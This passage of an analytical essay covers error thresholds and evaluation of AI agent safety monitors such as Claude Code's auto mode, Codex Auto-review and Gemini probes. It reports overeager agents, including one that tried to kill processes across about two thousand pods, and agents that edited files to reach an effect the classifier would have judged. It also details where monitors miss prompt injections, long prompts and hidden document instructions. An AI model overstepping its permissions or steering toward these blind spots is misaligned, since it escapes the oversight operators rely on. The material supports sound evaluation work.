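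A company that counts only its own losses will set the threshold too low. Suppose a wrongful suspension loses the company 1 unit in subscription fees and does 50 units of harm to the user. If the company ignored the harm to the user, it would suspend at 0.5%, the same threshold it uses for blocking a command.

Even when the operator counts everyone's losses, the rule minimises only the total. If the made-up monitor judged accounts instead of actions, suspending everyone it flagged would stop 16 abusers and shut out 49 innocent people. At the costs above, this would prevent 3,200 units of harm and inflict 2,450, so under the rule the operator should suspend them all. Anyone who thought it unfair to fine a random spectator at the rodeo will probably object. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent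 person to suffer. If that means punishing an innocent person is ten times as bad as letting a guilty one go, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%. Whether 20% or 91% is right for a suspension is a moral question that better testing of the monitor won't answer.

The possibility of a later correction reduces the average harm of a mistake only if staff actually make corrections, so an appeal form alone doesn't justify a lower threshold. Suppose a wrongful suspension does 5 units of harm when staff restore the account the next day and 50 when they never do. If staff correct nine mistakes in ten, the average harm is 9.5 units and the threshold is about 4.5%. If they correct one in ten, the average harm is 45.5 units and the threshold is 18.5%.

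A miss also does less harm when the action can be undone. Auto mode lets the agent edit most files inside the user's project without a classifier check, and Anthropic points out that users can review these edits through version control, which keeps earlier copies. The classifier does check a command that deletes a remote branch.

A stop does more harm the longer it lasts. If holding an account does its owner 1 unit of harm in an hour and 10 in a day, the thresholds are 0.5% and 4.8%. A flag with a 3% chance of being right would justify an hour's hold but not a day's. The hour only helps if somebody uses it to investigate, because otherwise the hold just postpones the harm it was meant to prevent.

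### Why a hold can be right when a ban is not

Doctors face a similar problem because they can order a test before deciding on a treatment. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) replaced the single threshold with two. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower threshold, treats without further testing above the upper one, and in between orders the test and bases the decision on the result. The thresholds depend on the test's reliability and risks, and on the treatment's benefits and risks.

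For an account, the equivalent of a test is a short hold while someone reads the record. Suppose the hold and the review together cost 2 units in every case, the hold prevents any harm in the meantime, and the reviewer always reaches the right answer. The expected costs are then:

| Probability of harm | Do nothing | Hold and review | Suspend at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1 | 2 | 49.75 |
| 25% | 50 | 2 | 37.5 |
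| 98% | 196 | 2 | 1 |

A hold has the lowest expected loss when the chance that a flag is correct is between 1% and 96%. The 20% threshold for suspension applied only because the operator could either suspend or do nothing. Once a quick review is possible, the made-up monitor's 25% flag justifies a hold but is far below the 96% needed for a suspension.

Reviewers make mistakes, and if they get one case in ten wrong, whether the account holder is guilty or innocent, a hold is the best action only when the probability of guilt is between about 4% and 66%. An operator with careless reviewers therefore has less reason to hold accounts and may suspend people on weaker evidence.

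A company can also refuse individual requests instead of suspending the user. If refusals at 1 unit each would prevent 95% of the harm, a suspension can prevent only the remaining 5%, or 10 units, and is the better choice only when the verdict is more than 83% likely to be right. A company that wants to ban users automatically should therefore show what harm a ban prevents that refusals wouldn't.

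### How deployed systems grade their responses

Claude Code's auto mode comes with soft and hard rules. According to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, a soft rule doesn't block an action the user has specifically asked for. Asking the agent to "force-push this branch" permits it to overwrite the branch's history on the server, while asking it to "clean up the repo" doesn't. This fits the principle of matching the action to the cost of being wrong, because a clear request makes the command less likely to be a mistake. A hard rule, such as the built-in one against sending private data outside, applies regardless of what the user has asked for.

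After a single refusal, the agent just looks for another way, but after 3 in a row, or 20 in total, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, users can't change these limits. Any allowed action resets the count of consecutive refusals, and auto mode resumes once the user approves the action Claude Code asked about.

Some of these handovers will be false alarms. At the 0.4% false positive rate that Anthropic measured, an agent would get about 20 wrong refusals in 5,000 harmless actions, which is enough to reach the limit. Three wrong refusals in a row are much more likely than that rate alone implies, because the mistakes aren't independent. For example, a server the classifier doesn't recognise can trigger a refusal every time the agent contacts it. Anthropic says that repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks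 information about the user's systems. They could also mean that a hostile web page has taken over the agent, and often only the user can tell which has happened.

In an unattended run there may be nobody to ask. Anthropic originally had Claude Code end the process in that case. According to its current documentation, the refused command doesn't run but the agent keeps working. Ending the run throws away a night's work if the alarms were false, while continuing leaves a possibly compromised agent running under a classifier that misses some dangerous commands. Continuing makes sense if the agent can only reach a test folder, but an operator could reasonably prefer ending the run if the agent has access to a company's live systems.

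Codex responds in much the same order. In an illustrative snapshot from Trębacz and colleagues, it stopped to ask the user 3 times, where manual approval would have meant 720 interruptions. OpenAI's limit of 10 denials in the last 50 reviews suits long sessions better than a fixed total because it depends on the rate of denials. That limit is a 20% denial rate, while the rate in the snapshot was about 1%. If the reviewer doesn't answer in time, Codex tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe.

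OpenAI's trajectory monitor judges a whole run of actions, so evidence can build up over several steps that would each look acceptable alone. It responds by pausing the session until the user decides, which is harsher than refusing one command. OpenAI describes the first version of its new safeguards as deliberately conservative and says it has since been reducing unnecessary interruptions. The pause works like the hold in the table, with the user as the reviewer. It causes little delay if the user answers within a minute. But the user may not be the person the agent would harm, and may resume too quickly if they are in a hurry to finish.

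### When waiting costs more than a wrongful stop

Getting a reason or a human decision takes time, and a harmful action may do its damage first. Let *q* be the chance that it does. If the action isn't paused in the meantime, the expected harm from waiting is *p* × *q* × C_miss. Suppose a command has a 5% chance of being harmful, missing a harmful command does 200 units of harm, and wrongly stopping a harmless one does 1 unit. If the command would finish in a second, *q* is close to 1, so the expected harm is about 10 units from waiting and 0.95 from stopping at once. If the harm would build up over weeks and a person can answer within the hour, *q* might be 1%, which reduces the expected harm from waiting to 0.1 units.

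Anthropic reports an internal case that called for fast action. In a long session, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods, which are groups of programs running on a shared cluster, and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. Anthropic says auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. Stopping them would have done little harm if the alarm had been false, so nobody should have let them run while waiting for an explanation.

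Asking the monitor to reason can also make it miss more dangerous actions. In Anthropic's tests of auto mode, the quick filter alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding the stage that writes out its reasoning cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. If a miss does 200 times as much harm as a false alarm, the filter alone would do less total harm when more than about 0.4% of actions were dangerous. That threshold is rough because the miss rates come from only 52 dangerous actions.

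Frequent false stops also lead people to turn the monitor off. Trębacz and colleagues warn that frustrated users switch Codex to a mode in which the sandbox no longer blocks anything. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed. An operator who treats every false alarm as a harmless retry will miss this effect, and may choose a stricter monitor that fewer people leave on.

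### The reactor trip

For decades, nuclear engineers have let machines stop expensive processes without human approval. In a typical pressurised-water reactor, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core. If the protection system detects a dangerous condition, such as coolant pressure outside its limits, it cuts the current and the rods drop in, stopping the chain reaction within seconds. The rods also drop if the power supply to the magnets fails. When a trip is spurious, meaning there was no real danger, the owner loses electricity output and the shutdown puts stress on the equipment.

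Designers limit spurious trips mainly by requiring more than one sensor to detect a problem. In a common arrangement, four separate channels measure the same quantity, and the reactor trips only when at least two of them pass the limit. Suppose each channel has a 1% chance of a false alarm in some period, independently of the others. If any one channel could trip the reactor, the chance of a spurious trip would be about 3.9%. Requiring two channels cuts it to about 0.06%. The system still rarely misses a real danger. If each channel also has an independent 1% chance of missing one, the system fails only when at least three miss it together, which happens about 4 times in a million. Designers also leave a margin between normal operation and the trip limit, so that small fluctuations don't cause a trip.

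An operator could also have AI monitors vote, but would struggle to make their errors independent. Two language models trained on similar text may misread the same command for the same reason. Kudum and colleagues found little benefit from combining models in their code-review test. Combining the second model's score with any of the three weaker reviewers did no better than the score alone, and adding the score to the strongest reviewer brought only a small gain that may have been due to chance.

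A reactor trip also has to leave the plant in a safe state. The fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, so pumps must keep cooling it. Stopping an AI agent can be similarly risky if it is halfway through moving a database. Blocking the move before it starts is safer than interrupting it partway, and a monitor that can end a session needs a way to identify the points where the session can safely stop.

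The reactor trip is a good precedent for acting without a person, but not for acting without a reason, because the trip condition is a published limit on a physical quantity. After a spurious trip, engineers can look up which channels crossed the limit, compare them with the others and replace a faulty sensor. If an unexplained score leads to a mistaken ban, the staff know only that the score was high.

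## Measuring how often the monitor is wrong

The cost rule needs the probability that a flagged case is really harmful, and an operator can only estimate that by testing the monitor. A sound test has six steps:

1. Define the harm that the monitor should catch.
2. Collect harmless and harmful cases.
3. Label each case without relying on the monitor's verdict.
4. Fix the threshold before the test.
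5. Run the monitor on cases that nobody used to build or tune it.
6. Report the false positive rate and the miss rate, each with an interval that shows how far chance could have moved it.

Anthropic published tests of auto mode in March 2026, when the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The figures are the company's own and are detailed enough to check against these steps.

| | Real actions by employees' agents (10,000) | Real overeager actions (52) | Synthetic data theft (1,000) |
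|---|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% wrongly flagged | 6.6% missed | 1.8% missed |
| Filter, then reasoning stage | 0.4% wrongly blocked | 17% missed | 5.7% missed |

### Defining the harm

Anthropic calls an action overeager when the agent is trying to help but goes further than the user would approve, for example by using a password it found. The classifier is instructed to treat anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. The same command can therefore be harmless in one session and dangerous in another, so nobody can label it without reading what the user asked for.

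A monitor's error rate can vary widely depending on what counts as an error. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, counted every call that a task didn't need as excessive, even a look at an account balance. Anthropic's auto mode allowed 54% of those calls, or 30% when the researchers weighted each call by the harm it could do. Anthropic designed auto mode to stop actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment, so many of the calls it allowed aren't misses by Anthropic's definition.

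OpenAI's results for Codex also depend on which harms count. Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review caught 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections (hostile instructions planted in material the agent reads) that tried to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. The rate drops to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included. They say Auto-review mostly allowed the extra cases because these weren't serious enough. That may be right, but a tester should set the minimum level of seriousness before seeing the results, because leaving out misses afterwards improves any monitor's score.

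Automated checks need the same care. *SNARE* (2026), which generates scenarios that tempt coding agents to overreach, counts deleted files as well as added ones. A check that counted only added files would undercount cases where an agent asked to tidy up deletes something it shouldn't.

### Collecting the cases

Harmless actions are easy to collect, but real dangerous ones are scarce. Anthropic found its 52 dangerous actions in sessions where an employee had refused the action or where it was flagged afterwards, so the set includes only those that someone noticed. If the unnoticed ones are also harder for the classifier to catch, its true miss rate is higher than 17%.

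Synthetic cases are easy to produce, but small details of their construction can determine the result. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) found that Claude Code overreached in 0.0% of scenarios that included a declaration of consent and in 17.1% of otherwise matching scenarios without one. That experiment measured the agent, but wording can affect a monitor too. Sharma and colleagues had to instruct the agent to propose each call they wanted auto mode to judge. When they put the instruction in the user's message, auto mode allowed every call, probably because it treated the instruction as the user's consent. To get a usable test, they had to move the instruction to the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions to the model.

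Matched pairs avoid some of these problems. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) note that one command can do different things in different projects. The command "make clean && make" normally deletes leftover build files and rebuilds the program, but it follows a script in the project that could delete the source code instead. They built 102 dangerous tasks of this kind and gave each a safe twin with the same request and command but harmless code behind it. Because the twin is designed to be safe, blocking it is a false alarm, and nobody has to judge each case.

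Qwen3Guard had a false positive rate of zero on the twins, but it also blocked none of the dangerous commands. Auto mode blocked 3.9% of the twins, and 62.7% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm. However, Wu and colleagues ran auto mode's classifier on an OpenAI model rather than an Anthropic one, so auto mode's figures reflect its rules and procedure more than the performance of the monitor that Anthropic's customers use.

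### Labelling them independently

Anthropic doesn't explain how it established that the 10,000 employee actions were harmless. If it assumed they were, some of the 40 blocks it counts as false alarms may have been correct. Suppose 20 of the actions were dangerous and the classifier blocked 17 of them. Only 23 of the 40 blocks would then be mistakes, and the false positive rate would be 0.23% instead of 0.4%. A few wrong labels can change the rate this much because the classifier blocks so few actions.

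Labels can also err in the other direction. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) checked 40 responses that an automated judge had labelled harmful, and only 3 met a stricter standard.

The labels also shouldn't come from a model closely related to the monitor. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code's auto mode on deliberately vague requests. According to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, Claude Opus labelled the actions and people verified its labels. Auto mode's classifier is also a Claude model. If both models misjudge an action in the same way, the test counts the classifier's mistake as a correct verdict unless a person notices.

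### Fixing the threshold and keeping some cases back

For a monitor that gives scores, the operator chooses the highest acceptable false positive rate, runs the monitor on a separate set of harmless cases, and sets the threshold so that only that share of them score above it. With a limit of 5% and 200 harmless cases, 10 cases score above the threshold. A threshold based on so few cases is imprecise, and Tehabsim and colleagues calculate that chance alone could push the real rate to about 9%.

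In auto mode, the wording of the prompt takes the place of a threshold. Anthropic tuned the quick filter's prompt on its set of real overeager actions and used the same set to decide what the classifier should see. It also measured the 6.6% miss rate on that set. Developing a monitor this way is normal, but it probably makes the reported miss rates too low.

Luck alone can make a prompt look much better on 52 cases. Suppose a developer tries 20 prompts, each with a true miss rate of 17%, and their mistakes are independent. The best of the 20 will typically miss only about 4 of the 52 actions, or 8%. The developer would pick that prompt and report a miss rate of 8%, but it would still miss 17% in use. Testing the chosen prompt on a second set of cases, not used to choose it, would reveal the error.

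In August 2026, Anthropic reported a retest that included unseen cases. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked auto mode, told Anthropic about some of the attacks that had worked, and tested the strengthened classifier on those and on others it had not disclosed. The miss rate across both groups fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic says the classifier now caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught, which suggests that the improvement wasn't limited to the disclosed attacks. Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, since the attackers were looking for weak points. It doesn't give a new false positive rate, so outsiders can't tell whether the stricter classifier also blocks more harmless actions.

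### What the reasoning stage changed

Auto mode's reasoning stage makes its own judgment rather than explaining the quick filter's verdict. It receives the same rules and transcript as the filter, with only the final instruction changed, but the error rates show that it overturns some of the filter's flags.

The filter flagged about 850 of the 10,000 employee actions, and the reasoning stage released about 810 of those, or 95%. The filter also flagged about 49 of the 52 dangerous actions, and the reasoning stage released 5 or 6 of those, about 11%. (The filter's 6.6% miss rate works out at 3.4 actions, so it may be an average over several runs.) The reasoning stage is therefore a second judgement that separates the two groups fairly well. The ratio of recall to false positive rate, which measures how much a flag raises the odds that an action is dangerous, is about 11 for the filter alone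 and about 200 for the two stages together.

Reasoning can also lead the classifier to drop a correct flag. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For example, one user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR", a proposed set of code changes, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the branch's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the prompt but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

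These tests don't show how much of the change came from the reasoning. The second stage's prompt replaces the filter's instruction to err on the side of blocking with an instruction to reason carefully, so some of the 810 releases may have happened only because the cautious instruction was gone. To separate the two effects, a tester would also have to run the cautious instruction with reasoning and a neutral instruction without it, and Anthropic reports neither test.

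### How far chance could have moved the figures

An error rate from a test is only an estimate. A 95% interval comes from a method that, over many repeated tests, would include the true rate about 95% of the time. For *k* errors in *n* cases, with *p* = *k*/*n* and *z* = 1.96, the Wilson interval, which *SNARE* and Wu and colleagues both use, is:

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

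A miss rate of 17% on 52 actions means 9 misses. The formula gives 19.6% plus or minus 10.2 points, so the interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The interval for 40 false blocks in 10,000 actions runs from about 0.3% to 0.5%. Anthropic's test therefore measured the false positive rate quite precisely, but auto mode might miss as few as one dangerous action in eleven or as many as nearly one in three. Measuring a miss rate of about 17% to within 5 points would take about 220 dangerous actions.

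A larger test doesn't help much if the cases are easier. When Anthropic later compared auto mode with human approvers, the classifier missed 11% of 1,053 staged commands, with a confidence interval of about 9% to 13%. But the company had chosen clearly dangerous commands, so the result is weak evidence of how well the classifier handles ambiguous ones.

The formula also assumes that the cases are independent. Sharma and colleagues generated many test calls from each of 97 tasks, and one error about a task may make a monitor's verdicts on all of that task's calls wrong. Treating the calls as independent would make the interval too narrow, so the researchers drew 97 whole tasks at random, allowing repeats, and recalculated the score. They did this 2,000 times and reported the range containing the middle 95% of the scores.

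A monitor that runs on a language model may also give different verdicts on the same case. When Sharma and colleagues repeated their test with identical input, any two runs of auto mode agreed on only 95% to 96% of verdicts. Across three runs, auto mode refused between 4 and 8 of the same 316 legitimate calls (1.3% to 2.5%). A single run could have given either figure, so a tester should run every case several times.

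### When a test finds no errors

Sometimes a monitor makes no mistakes in a test at all. In *Parallax* (2026), a security system for agents blocked 0 of 50 legitimate actions in its default configuration, which the paper reports as a 0% false positive rate. But a monitor with a true rate of *r* has a chance of (1 − *r*)ⁿ of getting through *n* harmless cases without a false alarm. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *r* gives approximately:

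upper limit = 3/*n*

If a monitor produces no false positives in n benign cases, the rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence limit on its false positive rate at about 3/n. After 50 such cases, the rate could still be as high as 6%, which is 15 times the rate Anthropic measured for auto mode.

Anthropic also commissioned a prompt injection test from Trajectory Labs. None of 720 attacks succeeded against any of three Claude models running in auto mode, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 0.4% on the attack success rate. But the 720 attacks were 72 scenarios run 10 times each. If a scenario nearly always ends the same way, the test contains only about 72 independent cases, and the limit rises to about 4%.

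Even the higher limit applies to the model and its safeguards together, since an attack also fails if the model ignores the planted instructions. In the same evaluation, only 0.09% of attacks on average succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks bypassed. At that rate, 720 independent attempts would produce no successes about 52% of the time. Although the result is good for users, it is therefore very weak evidence about the monitor.

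### From error rates to the chance that a block is right

Precision, the chance that a particular block is correct, follows from the two error rates and the base rate:

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

With auto mode's published recall of 83% and false positive rate of 0.4%, 100,000 actions would produce these results:

| Dangerous actions | Caught | Missed | Harmless actions blocked | Precision |
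|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 830 | 170 | 396 | 68% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 83 | 17 | 400 | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8 | 2 | 400 | 2% |

Given the intervals, the precision could be anywhere from about 11% to 24% if 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous. Precision depends much more on the base rate, which Anthropic hasn't published. The base rate is also difficult to measure, because if only 1 action in 10,000 is dangerous, someone would have to read 10,000 actions, on average, to find one.

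An operator hardly needs to know the base rate to decide whether to block commands automatically. Under the earlier assumptions about the harm from each kind of error, blocking is justified when the monitor's precision is above about 0.5%, and auto mode's precision would stay above that until fewer than about 1 in 40,000 actions were dangerous. Suspending an account requires a precision of 20%. A monitor with the same error rates would easily exceed that at a base rate of 1 in 100 but would probably fall short at 1 in 1,000, so an operator who doesn't know the base rate has no grounds for suspending anyone on the monitor's verdict alone.

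### Two hundred checks in one session

Small error rates add up when an agent works for hours. If a classifier checks 200 harmless actions and each has an independent 0.4% chance of a false block, the chance of at least one is:

1 − 0.996²⁰⁰ ≈ 55%

The average session of that length contains 0.8 false blocks. This hardly matters if a block only makes the agent try another route, because the session loses about one retry. If every block ended the session, more than half of such sessions would end by mistake. In practice that share would be lower because false blocks tend to cluster, so fewer sessions would have any, and those that did would often have several.

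Keeping the chance of wrongly ending a 200-check session below 1% would require a false positive rate of about 0.005%, one-eightieth of what Anthropic measured. By the rule of three, showing that a monitor is that reliable would take about 60,000 harmless cases with no false alarms. An operator who can't run a test of that size should let the monitor refuse individual actions but should require more evidence before letting it end a session.

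Refusal rates from deployment can also mislead if nobody checks the verdicts. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, the payroll company Gusto, included a refusal, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful without being disruptive. But if a typical session contained 26 checks, a 0.4% false positive rate would produce a refusal in about 10% of sessions even if no agent did anything dangerous.

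### What Codex's figures measure

Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests to act outside the sandbox. The sample consists of requests that users had approved, and users sometimes approve dangerous ones, so the remaining 0.9% can't be taken as Auto-review's false positive rate. Trębacz and colleagues warn that people who are tired or lack the expertise approve commands they don't understand.

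Suppose 10,000 such requests included 50 dangerous ones, and the reviewer refused 90 requests, 40 of them dangerous. Its approval rate would be 99.1%. It would have refused 50 of the 9,950 safe requests, a false positive rate of 0.5%, and approved 10 dangerous ones. A reviewer that approved everything, including all 50 dangerous requests, would have an approval rate of 100%.

These figures also depend on which actions are counted. OpenAI's 99.93% approval rate covers all actions, including those inside the sandbox that no reviewer looked at. Anthropic doesn't say whether its 10,000 actions include any that skip the classifier, so readers can't compare the two companies' figures directly.

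OpenAI measured recall on synthetic cases because its internal traffic contains too few dangerous ones. Auto-review refused 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions, such as unintended data transfers and irreversible operations. Trębacz and colleagues don't report how many synthetic cases they used, so readers can't calculate a confidence interval for this figure. Synthetic cases may also overstate a monitor's recall. People or models that write examples of danger tend to produce clear ones, especially if they work from the same policy as the monitor, whereas a real overeager action often looks like ordinary problem-solving. Auto mode missed 5.7% of synthetic data theft but 17% of real overeager actions, which fits this pattern, although the two sets also contain different kinds of harm.

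They also report 96.1% recall on a benchmark of whole runs, but this standard is much easier to meet because the reviewer succeeds if it would refuse any action in the run. A reviewer with an independent 28% chance of refusing each of ten harmful actions would stop at least one of them in 96% of runs. The first refusal might come after the agent had already done the damage.

In a test that Anthropic commissioned, 5.83% of attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review on, compared with 19.03% with full access. Auto-review mode therefore stopped about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, though the sandbox, rather than the reviewer, may have stopped some of them. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, and it notes that a newer version of Auto-review could change the results.

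### Auto mode on vague requests

Test cases can also be harder than ordinary work. Ji and colleagues wrote 128 prompts in which the user's goal was clear but the exact target, the extent of the possible damage or the level of risk was not. They judged 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the dangerous ones (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%). Part of the reason is that 36.8% of the 253 actions were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode allows without running the classifier. When an agent couldn't find the expected command, it often edited a file to get the same effect.

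The classifier did badly even on the 160 actions it did judge. It blocked 29.7% of the dangerous ones (a miss rate of 70.3%) and 31.9% of the harmless ones, so on these tasks a block was no evidence of danger. By Anthropic's figures, however, a block multiplies the odds of danger by about 200.

Ji and colleagues attribute the gap in miss rates to the difference in workload. An operator can expect results closer to Anthropic's if its engineers usually name the exact branch or job they mean. If they write vague requests such as "clean up the old stuff", the operator should test the monitor on requests from its own sessions before relying on either set of figures.

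## Whether the measured error rate holds in use

A test measures a monitor's error rate with the users and the monitored model as they were at the time. Later, users may paste in longer files, attackers may change their wording, or the developer may replace the model that a probe reads. When the cases a system meets in use differ systematically from those in its test, statisticians call the change distribution shift. It can make the monitor's published error rates wrong even if the monitor has not changed.

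### How a threshold drifts

Suppose an invented monitor flags every case that scores 60 or more, and some change then raises or lowers every score by 20 points.

| Case | Original score | After a rise of 20 | After a fall of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless A | 25 | 45 | 5 |
| Harmless B | 30 | 50 | 10 |
| Harmless C | 42 | 62 | 22 |
| Harmless D | 48 | 68 | 28 |
| Harmless E | 65 | 85 | 45 |
| Harmful F | 55 | 75 | 35 |
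| Harmful G | 75 | 95 | 55 |
| Harmful H | 90 | 110 | 70 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 60% | 0% |
| Recall | 67% | 100% | 33% |
| AUROC | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

The cases stay in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change. But the scores shift while the threshold stays at 60, so the false positive rate triples or drops to zero. A developer who rechecked only the AUROC would miss this.

When harmless cases start to score higher, a strict threshold's false positive rate grows by a larger factor than a loose one's. If scores for harmless cases follow a bell curve, a threshold 2.33 standard deviations above their average flags 1% of them. If the average rises by half a standard deviation, that threshold flags 3.4%, and if it rises by a full standard deviation, about 9%. A threshold that originally flagged 20% of harmless cases would flag 37% after a rise of half a standard deviation, which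 is less than double.

### Long prompts and long conversations

Google DeepMind's study of its Gemini probes shows which changes in the input do the most damage. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts and some conversations, chose the thresholds on separate prompts, and then tested them on material that differed from both. The long test prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, because the researchers had surrounded short requests with whole code repositories. Other tests used conversations that turn malicious gradually, known jailbreaks (wordings meant to get past a model's safeguards), and attacks that Gemini had rewritten as part of a story. These are the company's own figures for requests to help with cyber-attacks:

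| | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Conversation attacks missed | Jailbreaks missed | Story attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 14% | 99% | 63% | 70% | 48% | 0.5% |
| Selected new probe | 9% | 3% | 26% | 2% | 42% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9% | 6% | 14% | 9% | 21% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11% | 55% | 27% | 11% | 42% | 0.2% |

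The linear probe fails on long prompts because it averages its scores over every token. Fifty suspicious tokens hardly change the average in a prompt of 900,000. A probe that uses only the highest-scoring tokens avoids this, but a longer prompt is more likely to contain high scores by chance. One such design missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts, compared with about 1% of harmless short ones. As a compromise, Kramár and colleagues selected a probe that averages scores over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average.

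Language models used as classifiers have this problem too. Flash did well on long prompts, but the smaller Flash Lite missed more than half of the long attacks, and all four classifiers in the table missed more attacks in conversations than in short prompts. Training on long prompts cut one probe's misses on long attacks from 88% to 1%, at 22 times the training cost, but its misses in conversations only fell from 36% to 29%.

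An operator whose agents work for hours therefore needs test results from sessions that last for hours. OpenAI learned this when internal use of its long-running model produced failures that its existing evaluations had not captured. The company now recommends that evaluations match the distribution and length of real runs.

### Test prompts and real users

A detector's false positive rate can exceed its target on ordinary users' prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for several jailbreak detectors on 200 harmless prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, aiming for a false positive rate of 5%. They then applied the same thresholds to harmless prompts that real people had typed into chatbots. One detector, MTK, compares a prompt's activations with those of stored harmless and malicious examples. Its false positive rate on the real prompts was between 11.6% and 27.2%,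 depending on which of four language models produced the activations. Chance could explain a rate of up to about 9%. On a second collection of real prompts, the false positive rate was above 5% in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model.

The small calibration set wasn't the cause. When the researchers set MTK's threshold on equally few prompts from real users, its false positive rate was lower than with the threshold set on Dolly.

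Resetting the threshold on real prompts brought the false positive rate back to roughly 5%, but the monitor then caught fewer attacks. On the Vicuna model, a linear probe using the threshold set on curated prompts caught an average of 77% of attacks but flagged 16% of real users' harmless prompts. After the reset, it caught 40% of attacks. A developer who reports recall from one set of prompts and a false positive rate from another may be describing a combination that the monitor can't achieve in use.

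Averages can also hide near-complete failures. For one family of jailbreaks on Llama-3, MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 but caught only 0.2% of the attacks. On Llama-2, it caught 11% of attacks from the same family at a false positive rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%, because most of the attacks scored just below the stricter threshold. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore recommend reporting recall for each attack family at a stated false positive rate.

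### When the developer updates the model

Another weakness of a probe is that it depends on the internals of a model that somebody else may replace. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained linear probes on public language models, set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and then swapped in an updated version of the model without changing the probe. They ran 18 tests on 16 updates.

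The false positive rate at least doubled in 10 of the 18 tests. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12% while the AUROC fell by only 0.006. In another test, where Mistral's chat model was updated from one version to the next, the false positive rate fell to about a twentieth of what it had been, and recall dropped from 74% to 37%. This failure is more dangerous because an operator who noticed only that complaints had stopped might think the update had improved the monitor.

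Eight of the ten increases came from the first group of nine tests, where most updates turned a raw model into one that follows instructions. In the second group, where most of the models already followed instructions, the rate doubled in two tests and more than halved in one. The groups also differed in how the models received the prompts, so the type of update may not explain the difference in results. Replacing one chat model with the next is closer to the updates in the second group. A company that does this can expect many updates to do little damage, but it can't tell in advance which updates will do more.

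Safety training can raise a monitor's false positive rate far above its target. After 25 steps of training on a dataset meant to make the model safer, the rate at the worst-affected layer was 21 times its target, compared with 1.6 times after 25 steps on general instructions.

The operator can easily detect this drift by storing the harmless prompts that originally set the threshold, running them through the updated model and counting the flags. Across 156 tests at different layers, this check identified 94% of the cases in which the false positive rate had doubled or halved, compared with 2% for a rule based on changes in AUROC. The check also correctly cleared 89% of the other cases. Resetting the threshold on the stored prompts then brought the average false positive rate back to within 2% of its target in all nine tests of the first group.

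Shire and Kim used their own probes on public models, and they assume that an operator would leave the threshold unchanged after an update. A customer can ask a company whether it does this.

### Misses that look safe

A new threshold helps only if harmful cases still score higher than harmless ones. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested three released detectors of prompt injection, with thresholds set to flag 1% of harmless standalone prompts. The detectors missed between 1% and 14% of jailbreaks. But when an instruction hidden in a document changed the model's task without being harmful in itself, two detectors missed 69% of cases and the third missed 97%. Resetting the thresholds to flag 1% of harmless documents of the same type left all three missing at least 96%. Their AUROC on these cases was between 0.42 and 0.63, close to chance, so no threshold could have worked.

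A general language model that Biswas used as a judge ranked the same hidden instructions well, with an AUROC of 0.91, but missed 80.5% of them because the old threshold was too high for its scores on documents. It flagged only 0.1% of the harmless documents, so the operator had room to lower the threshold. An operator who finds a high miss rate should check the ranking first, because a detector that ranks poorly needs to be replaced.

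The detectors were also confident when they missed attacks. Biswas measured severity, the average of 1 − *p* over the missed attacks, where *p* is the detector's stated probability of an attack. Severity was 0.99 or higher wherever there were enough misses to measure it. Biswas acknowledges that the thresholds partly guarantee this, because a missed attack must have a *p* below the threshold, and the thresholds were between 0.004 and 0.028. But the average *p* of the missed attacks was lower still, roughly 0.001 to 0.007.

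Sending uncertain cases to a person or a stronger model, a common remedy, doesn't catch attacks that score near zero, because they don't look uncertain. Google DeepMind's combined system sends on only the middle range of its probe's scores, so such an attack would never reach the second check.

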